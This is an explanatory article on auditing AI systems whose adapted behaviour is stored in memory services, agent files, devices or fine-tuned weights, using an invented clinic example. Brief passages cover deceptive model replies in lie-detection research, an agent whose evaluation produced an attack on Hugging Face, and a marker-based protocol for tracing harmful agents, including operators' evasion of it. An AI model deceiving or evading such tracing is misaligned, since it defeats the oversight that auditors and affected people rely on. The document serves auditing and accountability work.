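# Auditing AI adaptation held by memory services, agent operators and personal devices

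## Where an AI system's adaptation is stored and who holds it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an organisation, the model developer, sets during training. The base model is the trained model before anyone adds anything for a particular user or task.

A product that uses a base model can change after release while the base model stays the same. Other software may save a customer's preferences or a note about a past mistake and feed these back to the model weeks later. Someone may also train a copy of the model further on their own data. A system's adapted state is everything stored after release that changes how the system behaves.

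An auditor, meaning a party that examines an AI system's safety and does not work for any of the companies involved, must therefore find two things, which different parties often hold. A holder is any party with physical or administrative control of adapted state. An intermediary is a holder that is neither the model developer nor the end user.

For example, a small clinic with two doctors and a receptionist might use an AI assistant to draft replies to patients and keep the appointment book. The assistant uses a commercial language model, which the clinic reaches over the internet and pays for by use. A separate company runs a memory service that stores facts from past interactions and returns some of them for later ones. The front-desk laptop runs an agent framework, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so that it can carry out tasks. The clinic is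 the operator because it set up the system and runs it.

In spring, a clinic's receptionist tells its AI assistant to drop the line "a doctor will review this request" from a reply to one patient, because a doctor has already approved that patient's repeat prescription. The memory service records this as a general fact that the clinic leaves out the line on repeat prescriptions. By summer, the assistant leaves it out for every patient. An auditor who enters a patient's message through a new account with the model developer gets a reply that includes the line. The same base model writes both replies, but the change is stored in the memory service and not in the model's weights.

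The clinic is invented, but the elements of the example are ordinary. Supermemory, a memory service, offers storage for the memory files of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model family. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report on personal memory as a layer separate from any one model, includes health as one of the two main uses. In one of its cases, a family moves to a new state and lets a clinic there read a child's vaccination history from that layer.

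### Why a model call leaves nothing behind

The inference provider runs the model and answers calls to it, and may or may not be the developer. Each call is stateless. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026), an engineering article on agent memory, explains that a call leaves the model unchanged, with no record of the exchange inside the model.

A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the application sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Anthropic tells programmers to do this in *Using the Messages API*, and adds that the caller can write the earlier replies attributed to the model. An auditor can therefore give a model a reconstructed history, but a history recovered from a caller does not prove that the model wrote the replies in it. Anthropic is testing one exception, in which its servers keep the conversation, but the stored conversation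 expires five minutes after its last request and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

An AI system with an unchanged model can behave differently over time because it receives different input. Red Hat's engineers showed this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They asked it to research weather data services for a hobby project, then opened a new session and asked it to continue. With its standard memory files, the agent had no record of the project because it had saved personal details such as names but not the task. With Mem0, a memory layer that extracts facts after every exchange, it continued the project and built a working program.

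*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) measured how stored text affects the sources that models cite. The controlled experiment covered six models and 3,000 trials, with identical search results for each question about the US midterm elections. When a model remembered a preference for one publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources in the answer. A remembered distrust of mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, though the effect varied a good deal between models.

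Further training instead changes the model's weights or adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour. Adapters are usually made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each call is still stateless, but it now goes to a different model, and the change can't be seen in the input.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a patient of the clinic writes in for a repeat prescription.

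1. User message. The receptionist pastes the patient's message into the assistant. This happens on the clinic's laptop.
2. Retrieval, which means selecting stored items and placing them in the model's input for one call. The framework reads its instruction files from the laptop's disk and sends the patient's message to the memory service. The service's computers compare the message with the stored facts and return the closest few, including the one about the review line.
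3. Assembly of the input. The laptop joins the standing instructions, the returned facts, the recent conversation, a description of each tool and the patient's message into one long text.
4. Model call. The laptop sends this text to the inference provider, whose computers run the model and send back its output.
5. Action. The output is either a finished reply or a command in a fixed format, for example to look the patient up in the appointment book. The laptop carries out the command and sends the result to the provider in another call.
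6. Writing of new memory. The memory service's computers go through the exchange and extract facts to keep. The framework may also add a line to its own notes on the laptop.

Steps 4 and 5 often repeat. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for programmers, answering one question about a customer-service ticket takes three model calls. The first outputs a command to list the memory folder, the second outputs a command to open a file, and the third outputs the answer. Claude only produces the commands, and the operator's application executes them on storage that the operator controls.

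The operator, the provider or both can assemble the model's input, as Red Hat points out. When an operator switches on Anthropic's memory tool, the provider's servers add a paragraph to the system instructions that tells the model to check its memory folder before doing anything else. The operator never sent that paragraph, so a log from the clinic's laptop would lack it.

According to Stanford HAI, most deployed memory systems rely on models reached over the internet to summarise, filter and check what they store. The clinic's memory service may therefore send patients' text to another inference provider. Many memory systems also merge duplicates, drop stale entries and derive new ones in the background. The adapted state can therefore change without any request, and a store that an auditor copies on Tuesday may differ from the one used for Monday's reply.

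### The four storage places

A hosted memory service stores adapted state on computers it owns or rents, and the operator accesses that state through an account. The clinic's note about the review line is stored this way.

Agent frameworks store their adaptation mostly in plain files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session with an empty context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how knowledge carries over between sessions through instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself from corrections and preferences. Files like these sit on the clinic's laptop, but in a larger firm they might sit on a server.

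An on-device store belongs to an app or to the operating system of a phone or personal computer, and is usually kept in protected storage that other programs cannot open. The clinic has no such store unless a doctor also uses an assistant on a phone. The store's contents can still leave the device if the software that summarises and sorts them sends them to a remote model.

The fourth place is fine-tuned weights, which may be a full copy of an open model after further training or only an adapter file. They are stored wherever somebody runs the model, and the adaptation in them isn't divided into separate entries. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent state in agents, notes that a fine-tuned change and a written lesson may carry the same know-how, but only the written lesson can be traced, deleted or reversed by itself.

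The table shows who can usually do what. Contracts and product settings change the details.

| Storage place | Read | Alter | Delete | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted memory service | The service; the operator through its account | The service's extraction and tidying software; the operator | The operator or the service, though only the service can reach backups | The service in full; the operator as far as the interface allows |
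| Files kept by an agent framework | Anyone with access rights on the machine; the agent | The operator with a text editor; the agent | The operator; the agent, where it has that tool | The operator, by copying the folder |
| On-device store | The app or system that owns it; the user through its screens | The app; the user where settings permit | The user, by clearing the data or removing the app | The user, if the app or device maker provides a way |
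| Fine-tuned weights | Whoever has the file can run it, but nobody can read off single facts | Whoever has the file, by training further | Whoever has the file, as a whole | Whoever has the file; for weights on a hosting company's servers, that company |

The model developer appears in the table only if it takes on one of these roles itself, as it sometimes does. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes memory in the company's own apps, which is on by default for free and individual paid plans. If the receptionist used one of those apps instead of the clinic's assistant, the developer would be the holder and no memory company would be involved.

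Deletion needs care in every row. Ding and colleagues point out that removing an item from a searchable store leaves its influence in summaries, cached inputs and any weights trained on it. An auditor may therefore find a deleted fact in a derived note, or a note with no source left to check it against. Restoring an earlier state is harder still, and only 27 of the 435 works in the survey expose any mechanism for doing so. That count covers research works, so it is limited evidence about products on sale, but it suggests that the clinic's memory as it stood in spring may be hard to recover.

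### What a complete copy contains

A snapshot is a copy of a system's adapted state as it stood at one moment. A complete copy, which has seven parts, is a snapshot plus everything else needed to rerun the system as it behaved then.

| Part | What fails to reproduce without it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | The rerun may use other weights, so no difference in behaviour has a clear cause |
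| System instructions | The role, the limits and the house rules the operator set |
| Memory store with edit history | Anything the system did because of a remembered fact; without the history, anything that depended on facts since changed |
| Retrieval settings and embedding model | The selection: the right store returns the wrong items |
| Tools, with their descriptions and recorded results | The actions, and every later step that relied on a result |
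| Adapters | All behaviour learned through further training; the system falls back to the base model |
| Sampling settings | The spread of replies across repeated runs |

The model version may be the hardest item to establish. *NovaFabric* (2026), the manual of a recorder for agent runs, warns that providers change both the weights and the routing of calls without notice. Hagar's software for the election experiment therefore logs both the model name that the caller requested and the name that the provider reported back. Names inside the operator's own software are also unreliable. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a label such as "coder" may cover different model versions or sets of permissions at different times. With a commercial model, the auditor gets only a name, not the weights, so once the provider retires that version, a rerun can be impossible even if the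 clinic's files are perfect.

Replacing the original model with a newer one can change how accurately its memory is read. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small open models each write memory from 48 artificial histories and then read the other's. When the memory was free-form notes, the exchange raised accuracy by 9.91 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 13.28 in the other. When the memory was facts in a fixed format, accuracy barely changed. Both models had eight billion parameters or fewer, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a large commercial model. Even so, an auditor cannot predict the direction of the error and so cannot simply correct for it.

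Auditors need the memory store's edit history because a reply given in June depended on what the store contained at the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about code, where a pointer to the "current" state is insufficient because the state will change before anyone reviews it. One known solution is *Springdrift* (2026), an experimental runtime for agents that keeps configuration, memory and logs in one version-controlled folder, which a single command can restore to any saved point. An outside auditor can also reconstruct the agent's behaviour from those logs without access to the running system.

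Ideally the history includes the original conversations. Goyal and Ray attributed 80% of the performance shortfall with free-form notes to information lost when the model first wrote them. When they tried to repair notes after a change of model, using the notes alone never restored 90% of the new model's normal performance in any of the 48 histories. Using the original history as well, they reached that level in 34 of 48 when the models were swapped in one direction. At the clinic, only the spring conversation would show that the receptionist meant just one patient.

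Retrieval settings are easy to overlook. Many stores find relevant items with an embedding model, a second, smaller model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Goyal and Ray replaced one version of such a model with the next. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so old and new lists fit in the same index without causing an error, even though they are not comparable. Converting the whole store to the new version raised accuracy by 11.90 points, compared with only 4.96 points for converting half of it. If an auditor rebuilds the clinic's store with the wrong version, the system will run normally but retrieve the wrong memories.

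The settings also have to cover what happens after selection. Hagar separates memory into its contents, how items are retrieved for a given turn, how they are represented as text, and how they are delivered to the model. Delivery may be through the system instructions, a hidden message before the user's, a tool or a file. An exact record of the input to each call captures all of this for past requests, but the auditor needs the settings to try new questions on the recovered system.

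If the copy uses tools, the auditor has to choose between live tools and a frozen environment. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which presents a testing framework for agents, distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again and may get new answers, from a controlled replay in a frozen environment. The clinic's appointment book has changed since spring, so a live rerun would mix the effects of those changes with the effects of changes in the assistant. Recorded answers help only while the agent makes the same tool calls as before, so the auditor also needs a rule for calls that have no recorded answer.

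Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is. The same framework recommends recording both the settings the operator requested and those its software sent. It also cautions that fixing the seed, the starting number for the random choices, does not guarantee that a remote service will give the same output again. Even a complete copy therefore reproduces a range of behaviour rather than the exact original output.

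Few auditors will get all seven parts. When one is missing, the record should show whether a holder withheld it or nobody captured it, a distinction that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends for audit records. An auditor can negotiate for a part that was withheld but can't recover one that was never captured.

### Whom the audit proposals ask

At least three parties hold parts of the clinic's complete copy: the inference provider, the memory service and the clinic itself. Under leading proposals for AI audits, nearly all requests go to a single party, the model developer.

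The fullest of these proposals, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), relies on the developer to provide access and records. At a minimum, auditors would have generous use of the system through its programming interface. For stronger assurance, they would also get the model's output probabilities, its internal activations and weights, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions without safety measures. The developer would also supply system prompts, logs, incident reports, records of computing use and board minutes, and make staff available for interviews.

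The proposal explicitly places auditing "upstream", with developers, because they control the basic nature of a system's capabilities and because one improvement there reaches many products. It leaves out companies that only deploy or integrate a model without significantly extending what it can do, such as the clinic. A company that hosts fine-tuning for its customers does not count as a developer either. Makers of agent frameworks are harder to classify, since the definition of a developer includes those who add significant system-level features such as tool use. The entry on the list that comes closest to covering a memory service is for inquiries with external parties about whether and how far they are involved. Those inquiries might reveal that the service exists, but they would not give auditors the store.

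Brundage and colleagues accept that upstream audits need to be accompanied by deployment-level assessments, and they argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. They are right, and the clinic example shows that an audit of the model also depends on an audit of the downstream company. At the second of their four assurance levels, auditors check that the developer deploys the same model and systems they examined. The clinic's model would pass that check even while the assistant kept leaving out the review line.

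In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measure how access affects an audit. They vary how far an auditor can see into a model, from its output alone to its earliest internal layer, along with the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own detection model. For estimating unfairness between two groups, queries and computing power mattered more than internal access. For detecting lies by language models, seeing the internal layer nearest the output raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The resources they vary do not include stored memory, and they mention documentation and deployment logs only as possible extensions of the method.

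For the lie-detection test, the researchers trained the detector on lies from Liars' Bench, an existing dataset of honest and lying replies by language models. They used the part in which a system prompt had told the model to deceive, and gave the detector the question and the reply but not that prompt. Retrieved memories often enter a model's input through the system prompt too. An auditor with this kind of access to the clinic's model might therefore notice that a reply was odd, but would still need the memory service to find the stored sentence that caused it.

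## What the model developer can still see

A developer that serves its own model has some evidence of adapted state. Because calls are stateless, any remembered fact the model uses has to be in the input, which the developer can log. Its logs can therefore contain fragments of a memory store it does not control. If another company serves the model, that company receives the fragments, and the developer may receive none.

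### Fragments of memory in the logs

At the clinic, the log entry for one summer reply would contain the reply and the whole assembled input, including the sentence about leaving out the review line. The operator's software doesn't have to label which text came from memory, so an auditor may have to infer this from the wording or from finding the same sentence in unrelated conversations.

The log can hold more when the model manages memory files itself. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model's commands to create, edit, rename or delete a file pass through the provider. When the model opens its memory folder, the operator's application returns a list of the files with their sizes, down to two levels of folders. An auditor can see the names and sizes of files the model never opened, and get some idea of how much the log is missing. The commands that change files are weaker evidence, because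 the stored file can differ from what the model wrote. Anthropic suggests that operators strip sensitive data before saving a file, and lets them choose whether a "create" command overwrites an existing file or fails.

Four things never reach the provider that writes the clinic's replies:

- Facts that retrieval did not select for any call.
- The store's own edit history. A change that somebody makes with a text editor, or that the memory service's tidying software makes in the background, leaves no trace in the provider's log.
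- The local effects of tools. The provider learns a tool's result only from the text that the operator's software sends back.
- Calls that the operator or the memory service sends to other providers.

These gaps limit the developer's own research too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, but Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered had gone through. It also could not reliably group separate requests into one agent's session. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, because that is its own product. An auditor who asks for everything the clinic's assistant did in June may therefore get all the calls from one account, including any made by other programs.

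Other providers can receive memory that the provider of the model writing the replies does not. By default, the open-source version of Mem0 uses one OpenAI model to extract facts and another to embed them for search, while the search index and edit history stay on the operator's machine. If the clinic ran Mem0 this way and used Claude for its replies, Anthropic would receive only the facts that retrieval selected. OpenAI would receive each new fact when the software embedded it, including facts that no reply ever used. OpenAI's logs could therefore be the better source for recent additions, so an auditor should ask which models the memory software calls as well as which model writes the replies.

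### How much of a store the logs reveal

A simple model gives a rough idea of coverage. Suppose a store holds N items and each call retrieves k of them, with every item equally likely and each call independent of the others. The chance that one call leaves out a particular item is 1 − k/N, and the chance that m calls all leave it out is that number multiplied by itself m times. The expected share of the store that appears in the logs at least once is therefore

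1 − (1 − k/N)^m

If the clinic's store has 1,200 facts and the memory service returns eight per call, 150 calls would reveal about 760 facts, or 63% of the store. If the clinic sends 90 of those calls to one provider and 60 to another, the first sees about 45% of the store and the second about 33%. An auditor can't add the two shares, because about 15% of the facts go to both providers.

The count m should include only fresh retrievals. An assistant that makes three calls to handle one message may send the same eight facts each time, so 150 logged calls may contain only 50 fresh retrievals.

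Real retrieval also favours some items, because facts about common requests come up repeatedly. If item i has chance p_i of being retrieved in each call, the expected share of the store seen after m calls is 1 minus the average of (1 − p_i)^m over all items. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's facts fill 80% of the places. After 150 calls the provider has seen nearly all of those 120 facts but only about 20% of the other 1,080, or 28% of the store in total. Each of these 1,080 facts takes 675 calls on average to first appear, compared with 150 if all facts were equally likely.

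For a steady mix of requests, expected coverage is highest when every fact is equally likely to appear, because seeing the same fact again adds nothing. The 63% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. The clinic's note about the review line would appear in the logs early because patients often ask for repeat prescriptions. A note about handling a complaint or a rare drug reaction might not appear for months, though an auditor may care more about it.

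The formula also requires N, which the provider usually doesn't know. If many facts appear only once, many others probably remain unseen, but the provider has to get a count from whoever holds the store.

### How long developers keep the logs

An auditor can often go back only 30 days in the developer's logs, which would cover 150 calls from a clinic that makes five a day. The table gives the standard retention periods from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, OpenAI's guide to data in its programming interface (API), Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Some customers, however, have contracts under which the developer keeps no logs, and a court can order a developer to keep logs for longer.

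| Service | What the company keeps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, content that its safety software flags as a violation | Inputs and outputs; the software's scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years for the scores |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context and outputs | 55 days |
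| Ordinary Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts that Google logs after its safety software flags suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |

At the clinic, these retention periods matter more than coverage. Under a 30-day limit, the receptionist's spring conversation would be deleted from the logs by summer. The logs would still contain the general fact that the memory service derived from it, because recent calls repeat that fact.

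Features that store data for the customer follow different rules. Some parts of OpenAI's API store conversations, agent state and searchable document collections, and OpenAI keeps this data until the customer deletes it. If an operator keeps its memory there, OpenAI holds all of it, and the coverage formula no longer matters. When a model on OpenAI's servers calls an outside company's tool server, that company's retention policy applies to the data sent there.

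Google also keeps separate logs that belong to the operator. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, logging is on by default for the main text-generation calls in paid projects that began on or after 26 October 2026. These logs last up to 55 days unless the operator picks a shorter period. The operator can copy them into a dataset with no set expiry, and a cooperative operator facing an audit should do so early.

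According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic clears a consumer-app conversation from its back-end systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep a copy without identifying details for up to five years, but an auditor would have trouble matching it to a particular clinic.

#### The rule for the strongest models

Anthropic has a 30-day data retention rule for its Mythos-class models, but has loosened it since June. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required this retention from 9 June 2026 on every platform that offers these models. The change affected organisations that had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep no data. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works.

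Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The default minimum retention period is now thirty days, though eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention. Anthropic intends this exemption as an interim measure until it can offer the arrangement described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. That arrangement will let customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search the records and send any warnings to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity but not the text. Under either arrangement the logs still exist, but the auditor has to get them from the operator.

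Auditors can also ask cloud companies for data. When customers use Anthropic's covered models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud company. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for Mythos, Fable and several OpenAI model lines for up to 30 days, unless the model's provider has approved an exemption. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers must also let Google share this data with Anthropic.

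Even when a log exists, an auditor may not be allowed to read it. Google Cloud restricts its logs of these outside models to abuse monitoring, and Google uses the Gemini API's abuse logs only to enforce its policies. Anthropic's staff can read retained conversations from covered models only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. A general safety audit doesn't fit any of these purposes well, so an auditor will probably need the operator's consent or legal authority to read the logs.

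### Tracing an unknown agent to an account

All of this assumes that the auditor knows whose account to ask about. People who deal with a harmful agent often don't. For example, the target of an agent called MJ Rathbun could not identify its operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect an agent like this to an account with an inference provider.

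No single party has all the evidence. The affected person or company can see the agent's messages or network traffic, but not which provider runs the model or which account pays for it. The provider can see the calls and the account, but not what the agent does in the outside world. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its own model evaluations. The evaluation had produced the attack, but this became clear only when the two investigations connected.

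The proposed protocol has four steps.

1. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a marker in content that the agent will read. It could be an invented reference code in a reply to the agent's message.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the content. It sends the marker and a narrow period around that time to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the model inputs from sessions that were active in that period. Unrelated conversations stay inside the provider.
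4. The provider ranks the matching sessions and looks up their accounts. It can then warn or suspend an operator, or pass the result to the authority for investigation.

The authority must be able to put content where the agent will read it. This is easy if the agent answers messages. Otherwise, the authority has to predict which page or file the agent will visit next and plant the marker there. If it guesses wrong, the search finds nothing.

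Searching for an exact code takes little computation, but the code has to reach the model unchanged. Speech recognition may transcribe it incorrectly, and software that summarises a long conversation may drop it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use markers based on meaning or form, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a page. Many sessions share any one of these properties, so the authority secretly draws a handful from a longer list, and the provider uses a trained classifier to search for sessions that contain enough of them.

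The researchers tested the protocol on synthetic conversations, on pages from a public web archive and on an agent attempting 15 hacking exercises on isolated servers. The search recovered every exact code they placed in the conversations and exercises. On web pages, the main risk was losing the code before it reached the model. Ordinary text-extraction programs kept nearly all of the most durable codes. When a language model extracted the text instead, each of those codes survived more than 60% of the time.

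For the markers based on meaning, the researchers planted five properties each time and got these results:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most to an auditor. If 10,000 sessions were active in the search period, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches, and 10.6% would produce more than 1,000. Requiring all five properties on web pages cut the error rate to 2.0%, but the share of marked pages found fell to 86.3%. Someone has to confirm a match before accusing an operator.

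The detection figures may also be somewhat high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text, and the researchers did not compare samples of equal length. They used their own test data, so the results don't show how well the search would work in a provider's live logs. In further tests against operators who try to avoid detection, how much evasion reduced detection varied widely across the settings, and evasion often made the agent worse at its task.

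The protocol assumes that the provider's log has a session identifier for every call, but Anthropic reported in February that it could not reliably link API requests into sessions. An exact code avoids this problem because a single call is enough to identify the account. Identifying an account from properties spread over several messages is harder, although if the software resends the whole conversation with each call, a single later call will often contain them all.

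The method fails when the operator runs its own copy of the model. The agent may still read the marker, but no outside company receives the text, so none can search for the marker and look up an account. Any log belongs to the operator the authority is trying to find. Chocron and colleagues leave these agents out of scope. An agent that uses an open model may still be traceable, because its operator may rent access to the model from a hosting company that keeps accounts and logs.

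### Questions the logs can answer alone

Within the retention period, a developer that serves the model can establish which account made a call, which model version answered, and what the input and output text were. At the clinic, the developer could therefore check whether the sentence about the review line was in the input before a particular reply. The developer could also resend the same input several times without that sentence. If the review line reappeared in the replies, the auditor would have good evidence, even without access to the memory service, that the remembered fact had caused the omission.

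An auditor cannot establish from the logs that a fact was absent from the store, because retrieval may not have selected it. The logs also don't show what happened to a reply after it left the provider. Anthropic warns that an agent that looks autonomous in the company's data may have a person checking its work later, and the clinic's receptionist may have been restoring the review line by hand. The clinic would know whether that happened, but the auditor has to go to the memory service to find out who or what wrote the note, when it last changed and what other notes are stored beside it.

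## Obtaining records from a hosted memory service

A memory service can supply more or less of the clinic's history depending on what its software does when a fact changes. Mem0, Zep and Letta handle this differently, and Mem0 and Letta have recently changed their methods. Suppose the clinic was using one of these services in spring, when the receptionist typed, "Leave out the line about a doctor's review. The doctor has already approved this one."

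### One instruction in three services

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design of the Mem0 service. A language model reads the latest message and reply, along with a summary of the conversation and ten recent messages, and extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the software finds the ten most similar facts in the store. The model then chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. If the clinic's store already contained "The clinic tells patients that a doctor will review each request", the model could have deleted that and added "The clinic leaves out the review line on repeat prescriptions". An auditor who read the store in summer would then see only the second rule.

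In April, Mem0 stopped updating and deleting stored facts and now only adds new ones, so both rules would survive. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information. Mem0 also now gives the assistant's statements the same weight as the user's. If the clinic's assistant had answered "I'll leave that line out of repeat prescriptions from now on", the general rule in the store could come from that reply and not from the receptionist.

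Mem0's *Platform*, a migration guide, adds that the new method does not reprocess older memories, and that customers who need the old behaviour can ask for it. An auditor therefore needs the date the clinic's account switched to the new method, because facts stored before then may have replaced others.

Zep stores memory as a graph, a network of items and the links between them. According to Zep's *Understanding the Graph*, it keeps raw messages as "episodes", the people and things they mention as nodes with short summaries, and the relationships between nodes as edges, each of which carries a fact. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a paper on a similar system, notes that Zep also summarizes clusters of nodes. The receptionist's message would become an episode, and Zep might link the nodes for the clinic and the review line with the fact that the clinic leaves that line out on repeat prescriptions.

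When new information contradicts a fact, Zep keeps the fact but marks it invalid. Zep's *Facts* lists four dates for each fact. Two are Zep's estimates of when the fact started and stopped being true in the world. The other two are when Zep created the fact and when Zep marked it invalid.

An auditor has to choose the right pair of dates. Suppose the receptionist writes on 20 August that the clinic has wanted the review line in every reply since 1 August. Zep could record that the old rule ended on 1 August, but it would mark the rule invalid only on 20 August. To reconstruct a reply from 10 August, the auditor should use the dates on which Zep created and invalidated facts, because the assistant still had the old rule that day. The real-world dates would show the clinic's policy on 10 August, which was not yet in Zep.

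The dates also depend on the software noticing contradictions. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports tests on Graphiti, the open-source library on which Zep is built, using 385 deliberately difficult cases. Graphiti's best score was 24%, on facts with time qualifiers, and it scored 13% on reworded updates. It lost some of these points because it rewrites text and the tests look for particular wording. Even so, a missing end date is weak evidence that nobody corrected a fact.

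Letta grew out of *MemGPT* (2023), a research system that moves text in and out of a model's limited input, as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. *Letta*, a review of Letta's code, describes memory blocks that the software places in the system instructions, a searchable record of past conversations, and an archive of passages. The agent uses tools to edit the blocks and write to the archive, so the model that answers the receptionist also decides what to save.

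Letta announced in *Our next phase* that it is replacing the block-editing tools with files. Letta's *MemFS* describes the new arrangement, in which each agent's memory is a git repository, a folder with software that keeps every saved version of its files. Letta hosts the repository for cloud agents. The clinic's agent might add the new rule to a top-level file, which Letta loads into the model's input on every turn. The repository would show the file before and after the edit. The receptionist's message would be in the conversation history, which Letta keeps separately.

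### What the exports leave out

Mem0's customers can request an export with their account key. According to Mem0's *Create Memory Export*, the customer supplies a schema listing the fields it wants, and can filter by user, agent, application or session. The customer can also add instructions, such as Mem0's example of using the most recent information where facts conflict. That instruction is sensible for a customer profile, but in an audit it could omit from the export the older rule that the auditor is looking for.

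The page-by-page list of memories is a better starting point than search results because it includes a total count. The auditor should still check that the request covers every user and agent in the account. In Mem0's migration guide, neither the list nor the search results include embeddings. The search results also no longer show the links between facts, although Mem0 uses those links to rank the results.

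A software update that changes search settings could give the clinic's assistant different facts from the same store, even if no memory has changed. Under Mem0's newer interface, a search returns ten facts by default, drops those that score below 0.1 and does not rerank the results. The older interface had no minimum score and reranked by default.

The auditor needs Zep's episodes and nodes as well as its list of facts. Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph* warns that deleting an episode does not rewrite the summaries of nodes it shares with other episodes, so the deleted content may survive there. A fact that the deleted episode had invalidated also stays invalid. A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) said the software records which episodes invalidated a fact. If one of these episodes is missing from the export, someone may have deleted it.

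Letta offers a single file for moving an agent between servers. According to Letta's *AgentFile (.af)*, the file includes the model's name and settings, the system instructions, the memory blocks, the tools with their source code and the full message history. Letta says this is everything needed to recreate the exact same agent, but the same page lists archive passages as a planned addition. The script in *Exporting archival memories* exports those passages separately. It removes their embeddings but keeps each passage's dates, the identity of whoever created it and a field that marks deletion.

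| | Mem0 | Zep | Letta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten facts | Kept under the new method; possibly lost under the old one | Kept, with dates | In the repository's history; the agent file has only current blocks |
| Deleted items | Missing from the list of current memories | Gone as facts, but traces may remain in summaries | Earlier versions of memory files remain in the repository's history |
| Embeddings | Missing from listed memories | Request separately | Removed by the archive script; the agent file names the embedding model |
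| Access logs | Request separately | Request separately; Zep offers controls for audit activity | Request separately |
| Retrieval settings | Partly in the customer's code, partly inside Mem0 | Partly in the customer's code, partly inside Zep | Partly in the agent file; settings for optional search software are on the agent's machine |

Zep keeps the receptionist's original message as an episode, and Letta keeps it in the conversation history. With Mem0's managed service, the auditor should explicitly request the source conversation, because the list of facts may not include it.

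### When the customer runs the software

All three companies have also published software that a customer can run on its own computers. When a customer does so, the company holds none of that customer's memory. The company can explain how a particular version works, but the auditor has to get the records from the operator.

The operator may unknowingly still hold the text of deleted memories. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, ran the open-source version of Mem0 on six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, such as a door code. They then searched for memories on those topics and deleted every match. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files on disk, because Mem0 copies the text of each deleted memory to a separate history database. In a longer run with 60 messages, six secrets were still in that database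 after 20 deletions.

An auditor of a self-hosted system should ask for a copy of the whole storage folder, not an export through the software's interface. The history database could show what the clinic's rule said before somebody changed it.

Older software may keep fewer records. Zep's *Soft-deletion and Purging* covers a discontinued self-hosted version that marked records as deleted, then permanently removed them in a purge that ran every 60 minutes by default. The administrator could lengthen that interval or turn off the purge, and an operator under audit should do one or the other at once. An earlier version of Letta's *MemFS* excluded agents on self-hosted Docker servers from git-backed memory, so an agent set up that way may have no version history.

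A managed store may behave differently on self-hosted software. Mem0 reports that its managed platform contains proprietary improvements that the open-source version lacks. An auditor who loads the clinic's exported facts into the open-source version may therefore retrieve different facts for the same question, and may need Mem0's cooperation to reproduce an old reply.

### Why deleted text survives

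The facts and summaries that a model wrote from the receptionist's message are separate records, so they can remain after the clinic deletes the message.

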